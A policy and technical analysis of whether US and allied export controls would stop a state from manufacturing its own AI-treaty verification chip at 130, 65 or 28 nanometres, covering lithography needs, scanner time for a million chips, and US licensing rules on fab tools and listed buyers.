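# Export controls and the independent manufacture of an AI treaty verification chip at mature process nodes

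## What a jointly agreed verification chip is and what it takes to make one

A verification chip is a small security processor that measures how AI hardware is used, or attests to it, under a treaty whose parties have agreed on the chip's design. It attests by signing a statement with a secret key held inside the chip, so that someone elsewhere can check which chip signed it and that nobody has altered it since. No such treaty exists, but proposals for one often include hardware of this kind. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, lists tools for its inspectorate that include mechanisms built into AI chips or retrofitted to them, and a remote switch-off.

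If only one side manufactures the chip, it could tamper with it, and the other side would have little reason to trust the chip with its security. Each side could make its own instead, but chipmaking depends on machines, software and licensed designs from a handful of countries. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict the sale of some of these to China, and China restricts the export of some materials to them.

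The verification literature has mostly not addressed whether those controls would stop a state from making a verification chip on an older, less demanding production line. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a recent survey of verification mechanisms, covers only technical feasibility and does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. It lists export controls among the means of enforcing an agreement, but they could also hinder one.

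### Why a state would want to make its own

The most developed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put a "guarantee processor" next to each AI accelerator (the large chip that does the training) and protect it with an enclosure that shows tampering or reacts to it. The processor reads measurements such as power draw, network traffic or the contents of memory, checks them against the agreed rule, and signs a certificate if the rule has held. Sensitive data can stay on the machine. The processor needs a clock, a source of random numbers, cryptography that does not leak keys through timing or power use, and a way to accept new rules only when the right parties approve them. It can be much smaller and simpler than the accelerator, so its designers could publish everything about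 it without giving away trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips, though they thought mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve.

A small chip made on an old process will almost certainly be too slow for two of the jobs Petrie and Aarne describe. They would ideally like the processor to double-check the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator. Their strongest design also passes the accelerator's data through the processor, and current network controllers handle up to 800 gigabits a second. A small chip can still hold keys, sign power readings, check licences, and answer the regular cryptographic challenges that show a device is still running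 with its original key. Petrie and Aarne think existing security processors of this class could meet at least a minimal version of their requirements. The minimal version is the realistic candidate for manufacture on an old line.

In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider three ways to get a chip that two rivals both trust: reviewing an existing design, designing a new one together, or having each bloc make its own. Even careful review leaves some doubt. Aarne and Petrie mention the speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, and they expect a weakness in physical defences to be even harder to spot. Joint design makes covert flaws much harder to insert, but rivals may be unwilling to collaborate as closely as it requires.

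The idea is therefore to use two chips for redundancy. Each bloc designs and manufactures its own processor to a shared specification, everything passes through both, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one chip then achieves little, because the other chip blocks its use. Countries outside both blocs can also rely on the pair, as long as they do not suspect the blocs of colluding. Redundancy raises the cost, but Aarne and Petrie think an increase in overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost would be bearable.

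They also consider a swap, in which each bloc makes the devices that govern the other's accelerators. That might work for the enclosure, but they reject it for the processor because a flaw planted in its licensing logic could let the maker restrict the rival's chips in unexpected ways. So the processor is the component a state has the strongest reason to want to produce itself.

In the paired design, something has to compare the two outputs, and both sides must trust the enclosure where this happens. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, but do not cover the details of integration. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single compromised processor could sabotage the accelerator. With two chips, it could do so just by giving a different output from the other. A third processor would allow a majority vote, but it is hard to name a third manufacturer that both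 blocs would accept. Some outputs should also differ even when neither chip is compromised, because each would sign with its own key and draw its own random numbers. The comparison would therefore have to cover verdicts but not signatures, or the chips would need a shared source of randomness. These look like solvable engineering problems, but they mean that the specification must define the chip's behaviour tightly while leaving each side free to choose its manufacturing process.

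In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that a state could skip these steps and simply inspect its rival's advanced chips. A leading accelerator has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. Destroying one chip to inspect it doesn't verify the others, because nobody can prove that two chips are identical. Harack and colleagues accept that a laboratory can reliably image a simple chip with much larger features, and cite work on Intel's Pentium, a 1990s processor. They do not say where the limit falls between the two, and leave it as a question for research.

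Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful. Engineers already strip chips layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope, for failure analysis and patent disputes. A verifier could do the same to a random sample, check that the scanned layout matches the declared one, and then check that the declared layout implements the declared circuit. Buying more copies of the chip and more microscopes would speed this up, because each copy could be stripped to a different depth and all of them scanned at once. But Baker and colleagues still list matching a scanned layout to the published design among the open research problems. Even a perfect match would not rule out a backdoor in the design itself.

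Sampling also works only against large-scale tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest pulling one finished device in a thousand for extensive testing. If 1,000 devices have been tampered with, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. For 100 tampered devices the chance is just under 10%, and for one it is 0.1%. Harack and colleagues note that under some threat models one tampered device is enough for an attacker, for instance if it gives an outsider access to a trusted group of AI chips and the unencrypted data inside.

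Both arguments favour older technology. The industry labels each generation of chip manufacturing by its process node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Mature nodes here are those of 28 nanometres and larger, which use flat transistors. A chip made at a mature node is easier to image, which helps the side inspecting it, and more countries can make one, which helps a side that would rather build its own.

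### An example chip

OpenTitan is a useful model because it already exists and Aarne and Petrie name it as a promising starting point. It is an open-source root of trust, the component whose keys and checks the rest of a machine relies on. The community interest company lowRISC maintains the design. Its project page, *OpenTitan*, describes the standalone version, Earl Grey, as a complete chip with its own processor, memory and peripherals. The Taiwanese firm Nuvoton supplies the chip, and Google uses it in several products.

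Only the logic of an open design such as OpenTitan is public. A working chip also needs analogue circuits, such as the entropy source that feeds the random-number generator, as well as memories and power circuits specific to the factory, and some vendor software. These are proprietary and usually closed. The industry calls each of them an IP block, a reusable piece of design that one firm licenses to another. lowRISC adapts OpenTitan to other nodes and factories as a paid service, so this is a known kind of work.

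The example here is a chip of this type in three versions, at 130, 65 and 28 nanometres. All three use the same logic but different proprietary blocks. A state that wants to make the chip at home has to license these blocks for its own production line or design them itself.

### From design to packaged chip

Engineers first write a description of the circuit in a hardware description language, stating what the logic does at each tick of the clock. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns this description into a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, the shapes that the factory will print on each layer. To produce the layout, the software needs the factory's process design kit, a set of files with the rules and device models for one production line. To move the chip to another line, engineers can keep the logic but have to redo the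 layout. Baker and colleagues note that these programs may not give the same result twice. An inspector therefore cannot count on getting an exact copy of the rival's layout for comparison by re-running the software on the public design.

A mask shop then writes each layer's pattern onto its own mask, a glass plate that carries the pattern at four times its final size. Light blurs features this small, so software distorts the shapes on the mask to make them print correctly. Some chipmakers began to base these corrections on optical models at the 130-nanometre node, according to *Evolution and Updates of Advanced Photolithography Technology*, a process review from Fudan University in Shanghai (Li, Liu and Wu, 2022).

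Next the wafer, a disc of silicon 200 or 300 millimetres across, goes round a loop:

1. Deposition tools add a thin film.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer.
3. A scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, one small field at a time. The light releases an acid, and when the wafer is baked the acid changes the exposed resist so that a developer can wash it away.
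4. Etch tools remove the film wherever the resist has gone.

Between these steps the plant also implants atoms that change the silicon's conductivity, polishes the surface flat and cleans it. It then repeats the loop for the next layer. The first rounds build the transistors and the later ones build the metal wiring above them. In each round the scanner has to line up the new pattern with the one beneath. The alignment error, called overlay, is a few nanometres on a good machine. From the 130-nanometre node on, according to Li and colleagues, plants print the transistor's gate wider than intended and then etch it down to size.

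After adding the last layer, the plant tests every chip on the wafer, saws the wafer up, packages the good chips and tests them again. Aarne and Petrie propose that someone other than the manufacturer test the treaty chips, which would be assigned at random to different test sites.

Nearly every step needs its own specialised machine or program, often from a different supplier, and export rules treat many of them separately. A state that has every scanner it needs still can't make chips if it lacks one required kind of etcher.

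### Which scanner each version needs

All three versions use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which print with light of 248 or 193 nanometres. The smallest pitch (the distance from one line to the next) they can print in a single exposure is half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can take in. The aperture stays below 1 in a dry scanner, which has air between the lens and the wafer, but can reach 1.35 in an immersion scanner, which has water there.

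Li and colleagues give the pitches and the scanner for the critical layers of each node. The last column shows the formula's result for each scanner's aperture.

| Version | Gate, metal and via pitch (nm) | Scanner for critical layers | Aperture | Smallest possible pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 310, 340, 340 | 248 nm dry | up to 0.70 | 177 |
| 65 nm | 210, 180, 200 | 193 nm dry | 0.85–0.93 | 114–104 |
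| 28 nm | 118, 90, 100 | 193 nm immersion | up to 1.35 | 72 |

Vias are the vertical connections between layers of wiring. No dimension in the table is 28 nanometres because the node's name long ago stopped matching any single dimension on the chip. The important row is the last one. Metal lines at the 28-nanometre node have a pitch of 90 nanometres, and the best dry scanner cannot go below 104, however skilled its operator.

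Other accounts put the breaks in the same places. Laser Focus World's *Lasers light the way to ever-shrinking chips* gives 130 nanometres as the finest line from 248-nanometre lasers, and SPIE's *Lasers and Moore's Law* dates the wider use of 193-nanometre light for critical layers to the 90-nanometre node, around 2003. In Design News' *Tomorrow's Lithography*, a marketing director at Nikon, one of the few makers of lithography machines, says that going below 65 nanometres takes an aperture greater than 1. *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* (Hofman, 2023) reports that the largest maker, the Dutch firm ASML, exceeded 1 in volume production in 2006, when its new immersion machine raised the aperture from 0.93 to 1.2.

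At 28 nanometres, only the critical layers need immersion lithography. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1060K* describes a 248-nanometre dry scanner as ideal for metal, via and implant layers at the "2X" node (20 to 29 nanometres). A 28-nanometre line therefore uses a mix of scanners, at least one of which must be an immersion scanner.

In principle, a plant without immersion scanners could print the 28-nanometre metal layer in two passes, each with lines 180 nanometres apart, which is what dry scanners print at the 65-nanometre node. The difficulty would then be aligning the two passes. Hofman reports that this alignment, called overlay, replaced resolution as the critical parameter when chipmakers began splitting layers this way. That seems like a lot of effort for a security chip when a 65-nanometre version is available.

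The same circuit takes up more area at older process nodes. If area scales roughly with gate pitch times metal pitch, logic that fills 10 square millimetres at 28 nanometres needs about 36 at 65 nanometres and about 100 at 130. This estimate is crude because memories and analogue circuits shrink at different rates, but it gives a sensible range for the next calculation.

### How much scanner time a million chips take

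A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. If each chip is 10 square millimetres, the wafer holds roughly 6,400 whole chips, after allowing for sawing lanes and partial chips at the edge. If 6,000 of them work, a yield of about 93%, a million good chips need about 170 wafers.

If each wafer goes through the scanner 40 times, once per printed layer, the job takes 6,800 passes. Electronic Design's *ASML ships new immersion lithography platform* (2015) gives a rate of 275 wafers an hour for the NXT:1980Di, an immersion scanner of that year. At that rate, one machine would finish the job in about 25 hours.

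About 630 chips of 100 square millimetres fit on a wafer. That is fewer than with the small chip, and each is more likely to have a defect. At a yield of 80%, 500 of them work. If defects are as dense as the small chip's 93% yield implies, only about half work. The table has a row for each yield. Its last column assumes the old lithography machine described in *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007), which handled 131 wafers an hour.

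| Chip size | Good chips per wafer | Wafers for a million | Exposures | Hours at 275 an hour | Hours at 131 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm² | 6,000 | 170 | 6,800 | 25 | 52 |
| 100 mm², 80% yield | 500 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 291 | 611 |
| 100 mm², about half survive | 310 | 3,200 | 128,000 | 465 | 977 |

Even the worst case in the table is about six weeks on one scanner from 2007.

Several of these inputs are assumptions. Forty layers is a round figure, probably too high at 130 nanometres and possibly a little low at 28. With 50 layers, the small chip takes 31 hours instead of 25. The calculation also assumes that one type of machine prints every layer. A real line uses several types, but they run at similar speeds, so this hardly changes the answer. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:860N*, a 248-nanometre machine suited to the 130-nanometre version, handles 260 wafers an hour, and the newer immersion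 scanner, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, handles 330.

Smaller wafers have a larger effect. Many 130-nanometre lines use 200-millimetre wafers, which hold fewer than half as many chips. On those lines, the large chip would take about 690 hours, or four weeks, at 80% yield.

The bigger doubt is whether a plant can run near the advertised speed. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* says the company's latest immersion machines have shown they can run more than 6,000 wafers a day, or 250 an hour, but a plant's typical output would be lower than the manufacturer's best day. At a quarter of the advertised 275 wafers an hour, the small chip would take about four days of scanner time, and the large one, at 80% yield, about seven weeks.

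A million is also the right order of magnitude. Harack and colleagues cite a figure of 3.76 million data-centre GPUs shipped by Nvidia in 2023, and expect the number of AI chips in use worldwide to reach the tens of millions. One scanner would need about 250 hours to scan ten million small verification chips.

Delivery takes longer than this, because a wafer usually spends two or three months in the plant, mostly in queues and in steps other than printing, and a line that has never made the chip will use up many trial wafers first. But the volume is tiny by industry standards, so a rule that cuts a state's purchases of scanners from a hundred to ten would barely affect a project of this size. A rule could stop the project by leaving the state with no working machine of some necessary type, either because it cannot buy one or because the one it has breaks down and nobody is allowed to repair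 it.

### Three meanings of independent manufacture

"Making the chip independently" can mean quite different things, and a control that defeats one of them may leave another untouched.

- With installed tools, a state uses the imported machines already in its factories. It needs no new machine from abroad. It does need spare parts, servicing, and supplies such as photoresist, and without them the line degrades at a speed that depends on its stocks and on how well its own engineers can improvise.
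- With new imported tools, a state buys further foreign machines, to open a line or to replace worn-out equipment. This depends on the governments of the supplier countries, for example through the licences that the Netherlands and Japan require for some scanners.
- With domestic tools only, every machine on the line comes from the state's own industry. This is by far the hardest, and it is the only version that a foreign government cannot interrupt by refusing a machine or a repair.

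Design software and IP blocks divide the same way, into those a state already holds, those it would have to license, and those it can write itself.

A verification chip is meant to free a state from having to trust its rival. Making the chip with the rival's tools raises two separate concerns, that the rival might corrupt the chip and that it might cut off the supply. Manufacturing equipment is a poor place to hide a backdoor in the logic, because a scanner prints whatever is on the mask and an etcher removes whatever the resist leaves bare. A backdoor is easier to hide in design software, which draws the layout, or in a closed IP block that nobody outside the supplier has read. Open-source design tools would reduce the software risk. This is an inference from how the tools work, and the verification reports do not test it. If it is right, a state could reasonably trust a chip that it made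 itself on imported scanners, provided that it controlled the design files and the masks.

How serious the supply problem is depends on what the treaty requires. A single run of a million chips needs a working production line for a few months, and the tools already installed might well be enough. If the treaty is to last for decades, with failed chips replaced and new versions made whenever someone finds a flaw, the line has to keep running after its first set of spare parts runs out.

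## United States rules on deposition, etch and other fab tools, 2022–2024

American export rules do not restrict most of a 28-nanometre production line. They target chips at 16/14 nanometres and below, so they would affect a state making a verification chip at a mature node mostly indirectly, because of who owns the plant or what else is made in the same building. The main exception is a state that wants to build its own chipmaking machines, because the rule on parts for toolmakers has no node threshold. It applies even if the finished machine would only make 65-nanometre chips.

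The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued these rules in three rounds. In October 2022 it put certain tools on a control list for China and restricted goods and American help for plants that make advanced chips. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lengthened the tool list, defined "advanced", and extended parts of the rules to every country under a US arms embargo, including Russia. In the third round, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) revised the list again and brought more foreign-made tools under US licensing. The newest US chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern AI chips, remote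 access to them and checks by chip factories, not fab tools.

An exporter has to check whether the tool is on the control list, what the destination plant makes, whether the buyer is on the Entity List, whether US law reaches a tool made abroad, and whether Americans are taking part. Any one of these can trigger a licence requirement. Most of the tests apply to goods under US jurisdiction, meaning US-origin goods anywhere and some foreign goods made with US parts or technology. The test for Americans also covers goods outside that jurisdiction. The bureau may still grant a licence when one is required, and it is much stricter in some cases than in others.

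### Tools on the list

The list describes machines by what they do. The 2022 version covered many tools "capable of" a given process, and companies objected that this included old technology. Commenters pointed out that plants had used one kind of tungsten deposition at 90 nanometres and above for more than two decades, and that an entry on thin cobalt layers covered machines widely used at 65 nanometres. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the cobalt entry, narrowed the tungsten one, and changed "capable of" to "designed for" in many places. It concluded that the tools it was adding were, with limited exceptions, useful only for logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below or with non-planar transistors.

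The table simplifies the main etch and deposition entries from that rule. Chemical vapour deposition grows a film from gases, and atomic layer deposition builds one up a fraction of an atomic layer at a time.

| Machine | On the list if designed for, or fitted with |
|---|---|
| Dry etcher, cutting in all directions | Removing silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon |
| Dry etcher, cutting straight down into insulators | Holes over 30 times as deep as they are wide and under 100 nm across, with pulsed radio-frequency power and gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds |
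| Dry etcher, cutting straight down | Pulsed power, the same fast valves, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements |
| Chemical vapour deposition | Cobalt fill, or tungsten fill that grows selectively from the bottom up |
| Atomic layer deposition | Tungsten that fills an entire interconnect or a channel under 40 nm wide |
| Atomic layer deposition | Titanium-aluminium carbide, a metal layer that sets the voltage at which a transistor switches |
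| Plasma-enhanced deposition | Insulator without voids in gaps under 25 nm between metal lines |
| Plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition | Carbon masks over 100 nm thick with stress below 450 megapascals |

The example chip clearly falls outside some of these thresholds. Metal lines in the 28-nanometre version have a pitch of 90 nanometres. If the lines and gaps are equally wide, the gaps are about 45 nanometres, well above the 25-nanometre limit. The first etch entry is aimed at gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate wraps around the channel, and none of the chip's three versions uses them.

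Some other entries could cover tools for a mature plant. The third etch entry specifies three pieces of hardware and no dimensions, so an etcher with all three is on the list even if the buyer makes nothing below 65 nanometres. Another entry covers certain silicon-carbon films in deep openings less than 100 nanometres apart, a limit that includes the 90-nanometre metal pitch. A mature plant could probably avoid such entries by ordering an older or simpler model, since plants were making 28-nanometre chips long before 2022. But the list does not include commercial model names, so the buyer would have to confirm this with the toolmaker. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new control-list entries and eight revised ones in the December 2024 rule, for tools, high-bandwidth memory and related software and technology, so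 the table shows the general approach, but some of its limits may be out of date.

Selling a listed tool to any buyer in China requires a licence. If nothing else about the sale requires one, the bureau decides case by case, without presuming that it will refuse.

Ordinary fab tools fall into two broad catch-all entries and generally need no licence for China. For them everything depends on where they go.

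### What the plant makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for any goods under US jurisdiction, listed or not, if the exporter knows that they will help develop or produce chips at a facility in China or Macau that produces "advanced-node integrated circuits". In the 2023 rule, a chip is in this class if it is any of the following:

- a logic chip with non-planar transistors, or with a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less
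- a NAND flash memory chip with 128 layers or more
- a DRAM memory chip with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less

The bureau defines these nodes using an industry roadmap published in 2016. Later rules adjusted parts of the definition, but the 16/14-nanometre line for logic was still in place in 2025, when the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on sales of fab tools to China. All three versions of the example chip have flat transistors and are on the permitted side of that line.

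A "facility" here is a building. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the word knowing that one building can hold several lines at different nodes. If a 28-nanometre line shares a building with a 14-nanometre line, everything bought for it from the United States therefore needs a licence, and the bureau applies a presumption of denial. This test alone would not require a licence if the 28-nanometre line were in a separate building. The rule exempts buildings that only do development work, as well as assembly, testing and packaging that leave the chip's technology level unchanged, so it should not affect the packaging of a verification chip.

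Exporters often can't tell what a plant makes, and in that case they need a licence for any chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list, including ordinary tools that could otherwise go to China without one. A distributor that knows some of its product goes to mature plants, but can't trace the rest, needs a licence for all of it unless it can separate out the shipments that won't be used for making chips in China. Exporters may not avoid finding out what a plant makes, and a signed statement from the customer helps but is not conclusive. Companies asked for an official list of advanced plants, saying that without one they would turn down legal business to be safe. The bureau said it would add plants to the Entity List as it identified them, but that exporters would still have to check the others themselves.

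The bureau responded to complaints about this test by saying that Chinese companies that are open about their capabilities would be less affected. But a state might well want to keep outsiders away from a plant that makes security hardware such as a verification chip. Suppliers would then have to treat an ordinary 65-nanometre line as a possible advanced one. Treaty inspectors could in principle confirm what the plant makes, but US rules have no procedure for accepting their findings.

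### Listed buyers and their subsidiaries

An exporter needs a licence to send anything under US jurisdiction, including spare parts for old machines, to a company on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that the December 2024 package added 140 names to the list.

How much a listing hurts depends on the licensing policy attached to it. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been on the list since December 2020. The bureau presumed it would refuse SMIC only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and judged the rest case by case. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained the record of two toolmakers' applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates, from January 2021 to late 2024:

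| | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Pending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toolmaker | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 | 196 |
| Another toolmaker | 39 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 66 |

The bureau approved 56% and 59% of the applications, and denied few outright. The data did not identify the tools, but the committee thinks they were very unlikely to be advanced. This is the best evidence on how the bureau treats a listed company's mature lines, although the data end just as the December 2024 rules came in.

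Until 2025, a company's listing did not automatically cover its subsidiaries. In September of that year the bureau issued the affiliates rule, which extends a listing to any company at least 50% owned by a listed company, and down the chain to that company's own subsidiaries. The rule was in force for about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China.

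When the suspension's first year ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule's return until 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) puts the extension in the context of the truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China made a matching move under an agreement from the latest round of trade talks. China extended by two months its suspension of an April 2025 ban on exports of dual-use goods to 16 US organisations. As of early December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed chipmaker can therefore still buy as an unlisted company, but perhaps only for another five weeks.

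Even in force, the rule would miss some relationships. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes a Shenzhen state holding company that owns three chipmakers and the toolmaker SiCarrier. The rule extends a listing from a parent to its subsidiaries but not between sister companies, so a new sister could buy freely unless the bureau listed it or its owner. The committee adds that Chinese companies can help each other evade controls without any ownership link.

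### Tools made abroad and American staff

US toolmakers can build their machines in other countries. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the three largest US toolmakers' equipment sales to China with all such exports from the United States to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024, so a growing share of the machines must have shipped from elsewhere. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around rules that applied only to exports from US soil. In 2020 the chief executive of KLA, a US toolmaker with factories in California, Israel and Singapore, told investors that a new rule would affect tools from the Californian factory.

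The foreign direct product rule addresses this by bringing a foreign-made item under US licensing if US technology went into making it, or if it contains parts made with US technology. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024) lists two new rules of this type in the December 2024 package. One covers listed tools going to anywhere in China, and the other covers a broader range of tools but only for particular companies on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis counts nine newly listed companies and seven older entries with restrictions of this kind.

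Both rules have a large gap. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, they cover tools from production centres such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, but exempt 33 countries. These include Japan and the Netherlands, which license scanners and some other advanced tools themselves. The committee argues that the United States could legally close this gap by claiming jurisdiction over any foreign fab tool, because every such tool contains chips made with US technology. It recommends doing so if the allies do not tighten their own rules.

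The remaining test concerns "US persons", a term that covers companies as well as individuals. Under the 2023 rule, they need a licence to ship, install or service foreign-made goods for a Chinese company's advanced-node facility, or to help someone else ship them. If they do not know what the plant makes, the requirement covers only chipmaking goods of the kinds on the control list. They also need a licence to supply foreign-made tools that match the entries for advanced equipment, whatever the plant makes. Individual Americans working for companies based in the United States or in allied countries are exempt. Anyone may also service those advanced tools at a plant that makes no advanced chips, an exception the Bureau of Industry and Security added to avoid restricting maintenance at mature plants.

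Chinese buyers have become more cautious than the law requires. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers now demand that toolmakers keep US citizens out of their supply chains and ship from outside the United States.

### Three buyers for a 28-nanometre line

No regulator or court has applied these rules to a treaty chip, so the analysis below is an inference from their text. It assumes a production line that makes the 28-nanometre version of the chip.

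The first case is a plant that belongs to an unlisted Chinese company and makes everything at 28 nanometres or above. If the plant shows its suppliers what it makes, it can buy ordinary US deposition and etch tools without a licence, and American engineers can install and repair them. If it wants an etcher that is on the control list, the toolmaker has to apply for a licence, and the bureau decides case by case. The same applies at 65 and 130 nanometres, where fewer tools are near a control threshold. In this case, the US rules do very little to stop a state from making the chip.

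A mature plant owned by SMIC has less certain access to US tools. If its operating company is named on the Entity List, every US tool and spare part needs a licence. The two toolmakers' records suggest that the bureau would often grant one, but each application takes time and a later administration could change the policy. If the operating company is an unlisted subsidiary, it can buy on the same terms as the plant in the previous paragraph while the affiliates rule is suspended, as long as SMIC itself is not a party to the sale. If the 28-nanometre line is in the same building as an advanced one, the bureau presumes refusal whichever SMIC company runs it. In all these cases the plant could still buy from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, subject to those countries' licences.

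Under the 2023 rule, any component on the US control list needs a licence if it will be used in China to develop or produce front-end chipmaking equipment for a Chinese company. "Front-end" covers every step from the blank wafer to the finished one. The rule applies even to parts for ordinary tools that China may import freely, so an American company can sell a Chinese plant a complete 28-nanometre etcher without a licence but needs one to sell a Chinese toolmaker listed parts for a similar machine.

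Several commenters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to exempt tools for older chips. It declined, saying that many tools work at any node and that a Chinese tool industry would erode the other controls. Since 2023, however, the rule has excluded goods that are not on the control list, which one commenter said included screws and tubing. It also excludes replacement parts for finished machines already in use in a chip plant. If a foreign company offers an equivalent part outside US jurisdiction, the bureau presumes it will approve a license for the American one. CSIS writes that Chinese toolmakers can no longer legally obtain US subcomponents or expertise. Given these exceptions, that is slightly overstated, though not for toolmakers on the Entity List.

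US rules obstruct manufacture with only domestic tools more than they obstruct the other two kinds of independence, because domestic toolmakers have to do without most controlled American parts.

### What happened to sales

China kept buying foreign chipmaking tools after the rules took effect. The House Select Committee on the CCP collected sales data from the five companies that supply 80–85% of the world market for these tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 39% of their combined revenue and 66% more than in 2022. CSIS found that the US companies' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024.

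Much of this buying was probably stockpiling. In July 2024 the chief executives of the toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to absorb the tools they had bought. CSIS takes this to mean that many machines were still waiting to be installed. The stockpile matters for a treaty chip because a run of a million chips needs so little machine time that tools bought before 2025 could handle it even if all tool sales stopped.

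Listings did affect who sold to whom. The House Select Committee on the CCP examined sales to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list when they bought. It counted military and investment lists as well as the Entity List, so many of these sales needed no licence, and the committee does not allege that any were illegal. Between 2022 and 2024, the three US companies' sales to this group fell by 56%, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to the group more than tripled as a share of their revenue, reaching $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively in 2024. One would expect this when only one of the three supplier countries applies a rule in full. It does not prove that the foreign companies took the US companies' business, since ASML's main product, the scanner, has no American competitor. Tokyo Electron is a better test of that because it competes directly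 with the US companies in etch and deposition.

The committee also suggests that other companies were buying tools in place of restricted ones. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies under restriction by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. If the first group is part of the second, sales to the companies restricted later must have risen by about $2.9 billion. The committee may be right, but choosing the companies in hindsight exaggerates the pattern. The government was more likely to list a company in December 2024 if it had just become a large buyer, so a group chosen this way would show rising purchases even if no company was buying in place of another.

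The controls seem to have worked better against advanced plants. According to the same report, China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown little since 2020, while its share of older chips has kept rising.

### Whether mature plants supply advanced ones

Critics of the present rules think that controls cannot reliably separate mature plants from advanced ones, because much of the equipment works in both. An unlisted company can buy such "node-agnostic" tools without a licence and then pass them to an advanced plant, or use them to make more advanced chips than it declared. The House Select Committee on the CCP points to orders for one older model of ASML immersion scanner, which nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The buyers were supposedly mature plants, but the machine can also make 7-nanometre chips. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese chipmakers might resell whole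 production lines to military suppliers. The bureau replied that such transfers already need permission and that toolmakers usually have staff on site.

This evidence shows opportunity and motive more than actual leakage. The committee did not investigate illegal activity and documents no specific machine moving from a mature plant to an advanced one. Its finding that advanced capacity has grown slowly suggests some limit on leakage so far, although tools still in storage would not have added to that capacity. CSIS thinks it likely that Chinese companies are trying to use unrestricted tools in advanced work.

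Opponents of wider rules say they would reduce American companies' sales, and therefore their research funding, while giving China more reason to develop replacements. Many companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that foreign customers were already designing American parts out of their products. Fear of controls can have the same effect. According to CSIS, the Chinese memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant US control applied to it, and had more than 800 people working on it full time.

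CSIS nevertheless rejects both arguments. China set targets for replacing foreign tools in 2015, before the first of the recent controls, and its toolmakers' research spending grew very fast both before and after the controls. The controls made China more eager to replace American tools but also made foreign help harder to get. As for lost sales, ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that demand for tools follows world demand for wafers, wherever the plants are.

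That last argument is convincing for advanced tools, because Taiwan, South Korea and the United States want the same machines, but it is weaker for mature ones. CSIS itself notes that companies elsewhere hesitate to build mature plants because they fear a glut of Chinese chips. Unless a ban removed that fear, sales elsewhere might not replace all of the lost Chinese sales. The evidence on substitution is less clear, because nobody can observe how fast Chinese toolmakers would have grown without controls.

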